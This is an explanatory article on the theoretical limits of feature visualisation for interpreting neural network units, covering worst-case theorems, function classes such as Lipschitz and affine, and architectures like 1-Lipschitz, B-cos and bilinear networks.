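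Theorem 2 concerns an easier question, whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Write 1[…] for a quantity that is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. For the same classes and also for convex functions, every non-constant f and every D have an f′ in the class with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

max over x of |1[f′(x) > m] − 1[D(Φ(f′))(x) > m]| = 1

So the auditor picks the wrong half of the range for at least one image. In the example, this happens at x = 0.5, where one unit is near its minimum and the other near its maximum.

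To prove Theorem 1, Geirhos and colleagues keep the extreme inputs and values of f and replace everything else. Suppose x_min is less than x_max. They define f₁ to stay at f_min until halfway between the two and then rise in a straight line to f_max. They define f₂ to complete its rise by the halfway point and then stay at f_max. At that point, f₁ equals f_min and f₂ equals f_max. If g is the decoder's prediction there,

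f_max − f_min = |f₁ − f₂| ≤ |f₁ − g| + |g − f₂|

so at least one of the two errors is half the range or more, and the function with that error serves as f′. The same pair proves Theorem 2 for every class except convex functions, which need a different pair. The proofs use inputs of one number, and the researchers extend them to images by applying the construction to each coordinate.

The flat stretches leave a small gap in the proof. The proof assumes that a visualisation method returns x_min, but f₁ takes its lowest value at many inputs, and the method could return any of them. The late-rising and early-rising units avoid this problem because each has only one strongest and one weakest input. They force an error of 0.495 instead of 0.5, and steeper versions bring the error arbitrarily close to 0.5.

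### What would an auditor have to know?

An auditor who knows something about the unit can rule out some functions. The table lists the researchers' conclusions about whether this makes predictions from the visualisation reliable.

| What the auditor knows about f | Exact value of f(x)? | Value within a small error? | Closer to maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| Neural network | No | No | No |
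| Trained neural network | No | No | No |
| Lipschitz, with known constant L | No | No | Only for small L |
| Piecewise affine | No | No | No |
| Monotonic | No | No | No |
| Convex | No | No | No |
| Affine, several inputs | No | No | No |
| Affine, one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Knowing that the function is a **neural network** does not help, because f₁ and f₂ consist of straight pieces, and a large enough ReLU network can reproduce any such function exactly. Knowing that the network is trained does not help either. If the label for input x is 1 with probability f₁(x) and 0 otherwise, the average label at x is f₁(x), and common losses such as squared error are lowest when the network predicts that average. f₁ is therefore the ideal result of this training task, and f₂ is the ideal result of the same task with labels drawn using f₂. This argument doesn't show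 that anyone would set such tasks or that training would find these solutions.

Monotonic functions fail because f₁ and f₂ never switch between increasing and decreasing. For example, if an image unit responds more whenever any pixel gets brighter, its strongest input is a plain white image. All such units share that visualisation, whichever pixels affect them most.

Between any two of its points, a convex function never rises above the straight line joining them. For convex functions, the paper proves only that the worst-case error is at least a quarter of the range, which leaves open whether convexity helps a little. It does not help in the worst case. The late-rising unit and the straight line f(x) = x are both convex and have the same extremes. At x = 0.99 their activations are 0.01 and 0.99, so a decoder must be wrong by at least 0.49 about one of them.

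**Affine functions** are weighted sums of the inputs plus a constant. With one input, two points determine the line. With two inputs, consider

0.99x₁ + 0.01(1 − x₂) and 0.01x₁ + 0.99(1 − x₂)

Both functions have their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01. In general, the strongest input of an affine function is white wherever a weight is positive and black wherever it is negative, so it shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes.

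The paper's appendix makes an exception for affine functions of two inputs whose minimum is at (0, 0), but this seems to be a mistake. The functions 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both have their minimum at (0, 0) and their maximum at (1, 1), but they differ by 0.8 at (1, 0). The problem arises whenever both weights are non-zero.

If a method limits the image's overall size instead of each pixel, as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009, the strongest input to an affine unit points in the direction of the unit's weights. The weights and constant can then be calculated from the strongest and weakest inputs and their activations. For example, if a unit has weights (0.3, 0.4) and a constant of 0.5, and inputs have length 1, the strongest input is (0.6, 0.8), with an activation of 1. The opposite input is the weakest, with an activation of 0. The midpoint of the two activations, 0.5, is the constant.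 Half the difference between them, also 0.5, is the length of the weight vector, so the weights are 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.3, 0.4). Geirhos and colleagues mention that regularisation could make this kind of recovery possible for affine functions, but deep networks are not affine.

**Lipschitz functions** have a limit on how fast they change. If no pixel changes by more than some amount, the activation changes by at most L times that amount. In the one-pixel example, the straight line is the only possible function when L = 1, so the auditor can predict everything. From L = 2 upwards, both f₁ and f₂ are possible, and the midpoint is again the best guess. With L = 1.5, the activation at x = 0.2 is at most 0.3, so it must be closer to the minimum, but at x = 0.5 it could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The auditor can tell which extreme the activation is closer to in the outer thirds of the range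 but not in the middle third, so "only for small L" in the table slightly overstates what the auditor can predict.

Ordinary networks are far outside this region. If changing each pixel by 8/255 can take a unit from the bottom of its range to the top, its L is at least 255/8, or about 32.

### Does the worst case matter?

The theorems show that every non-constant unit shares its visualisation with some unit that would mislead the same reader, so a visualisation cannot guarantee that the reader understands the unit correctly. They do not show that most visualisations mislead, or how often training produces misleading units. Geirhos and colleagues argue that nobody can dismiss their counterexamples as oddities that training would never find, because the counterexamples are very simple functions and belong to large families of similar ones. They concede that estimating how often such functions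 arise would require knowing which functions networks tend to learn from realistic data, which is a large open problem.

That reply is only partly convincing. A function of one pixel that stays low and then rises is simple, but we can infer little from that about which functions of 150,000 pixel values a network learns from photographs.

Another objection is that the error depends on a single bad image, which might be meaningless static. For black boxes, the conclusion also holds for average error. The late-rising and early-rising units differ by 0.98 on average over all values of x, so every decoder has an average error of at least 0.49 on one of them. The paper instead argues that its results carry over to average error, apart from a constant factor, because maximum and average error are equivalent. This isn't true for functions in general, since a narrow spike can have a large maximum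 and a tiny average.

Testing a unit on randomly chosen photographs is still sensible, even if the unit could be any function at all. Measuring its activation on a million photographs would guarantee nothing about the next one, but random sampling supports conclusions about the average even when the worst case is unknown. For example, if the explanation "this unit responds to fur" predicts the unit's response correctly on 80% of 1,000 randomly chosen photographs, the standard error of that estimate is only about 1.3 percentage points.

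*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) looks for guarantees of this kind. It treats an explanation as a concept and scores how well the concept matches the unit across a set of images, for instance by the probability that the two agree. This justification doesn't extend to visualisations or a unit's top natural images, because both are chosen for the strong responses they produce rather than sampled at random. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave very differently close to them.

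In practice, people also use other knowledge, which may include the unit's class, the network's accuracy or what similar units do. In experiments by Borowski and colleagues, people predicted units' responses from synthetic images well above chance. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because a person's way of reading pictures may suit the units in the experiment but would fail on other units with the same pictures, and the person cannot tell in advance which kind of unit they are looking at.

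The experiments are nevertheless some evidence that ordinary training often produces units that people can interpret, at least on the most extreme photographs. The evidence fits the theory better near the 99th percentile of activation, where Zimmermann and colleagues found that accuracy with synthetic images was close to chance. The scores may also need careful interpretation. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) argues that people can find the answer in such forced-choice tests by elimination, which makes the true chance level differ between networks.

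### Networks built to be easier to visualise

Geirhos and colleagues see two ways forward. One is to abandon activation maximisation, as Görgün and colleagues partly do by matching the activations of real images. The other is to build networks that we can assume more about, for example by making their units more linear.

One study tested whether people find more linear units easier to interpret, using 84 units of Inception-V1 and the interpretability scores that Zimmermann and colleagues had collected for them. For each unit, it started from 20 photographs that strongly activated the unit, ran 512 steps of the visualisation procedure on each, and measured the angle between successive gradients. A linear unit has the same gradient everywhere, so the angle would be zero. Units with smaller angles at the start of the procedure were easier for people to interpret (Spearman's correlation −0.36,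 p = 0.001).

The relationship weakened when the researchers included later steps. A second measure, how far the ascent strays from a straight line between its first and last images, had no relationship with the scores (0.02, p = 0.86). The researchers call the evidence very preliminary. Since they tried several path lengths and two measures, the p-value for the best result probably makes it look stronger than it is.

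Limiting the Lipschitz constant is another option, but an auditor has to know the constant. Calculating it exactly for an existing network is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so in practice it would take far too long for a large one. Multiplying the constants of all the layers quickly gives an upper limit, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, warn that this limit can be very loose. For example, if each of ten layers can at most double the difference between two inputs, the limit is 1,024, even if the whole network never multiplies a difference by close to that much.

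One can instead build the limit into the network. Before Geirhos and colleagues made their proposal, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*. In the published examples, the visualisations of a ResNet-50 built this way show recognisable goldfish and butterflies, while those of the ordinary version are noisy. The constrained network was less accurate on ImageNet, at 67% instead of 75%, or 70% with twice as many weights, and training took three to six times as long. Hu and colleagues have since scaled such networks to between one and two billion weights, using layers that preserve distances so that the product of the layers' limits is a tight limit for the whole network. They were aiming for robustness to adversarial examples, not visualisation.

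A constant of 1 does not by itself provide the missing guarantee. For these networks, the distance between two images is the length of their whole difference, which can reach several hundred for 224 by 224 colour images. If a unit's weakest and strongest inputs are 200 apart, a constant of 1 allows both f₁ and f₂ unless the unit's activations span more than 100. The clearer pictures are therefore encouraging, but the theory doesn't imply that they are reliable.

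B-cos networks replace the usual weighted sum with one that shrinks as the angle between input and weights grows, so a unit responds strongly only to inputs that align closely with its weights. *B-cosification* (2024) converts ordinary networks into this form by fine-tuning. For any one image, the whole network then acts like a single set of weights that people can view as a picture. But as *B-cos GNNs* (2026) explains, these weights depend on the input, so the weights for a unit's strongest input may not describe its response to another image.

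The same limit applies to a method that leaves the network unchanged. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) replaces the gradient with a smoother direction that lets through some of the signal a ReLU would block. Ten steps from an ordinary photograph produce clear features of a chosen class, where gradient ascent produces mostly noise. Ostrich necks and eyes appear even in photographs without ostriches, so the result shows what the network associates with the class, given the starting photograph.

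Bilinear layers come closest to solving the problem, because one can read a unit's whole function from its weights. Such a layer multiplies two weighted sums of the input together and has no other nonlinearity. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, write the output for any chosen direction, such as the score for a class, as

Σ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)²

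where each vᵢ is a pattern that one can display as an image and λᵢ is its strength. The patterns and strengths together are the function, so nobody has to guess what happens between its extremes.

One test of the decomposition used a small classifier that should answer "true" if a handwritten digit resembles one particular "1" or the negative of that image. Activation maximisation from a single start could find one of these and miss the other. The decomposition gave one strong positive pattern, v, which was enough for the whole task because squaring makes the response to v and −v the same.

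Among image models, Pearce and colleagues applied the method only to shallow networks trained on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. Deeper networks are much harder to analyse this way, because each pattern in one layer depends on patterns in the layer before. According to *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), the number of first-layer patterns is the network's width raised to the power of the number of layers, which is about 134 million for a three-layer network of width 512.
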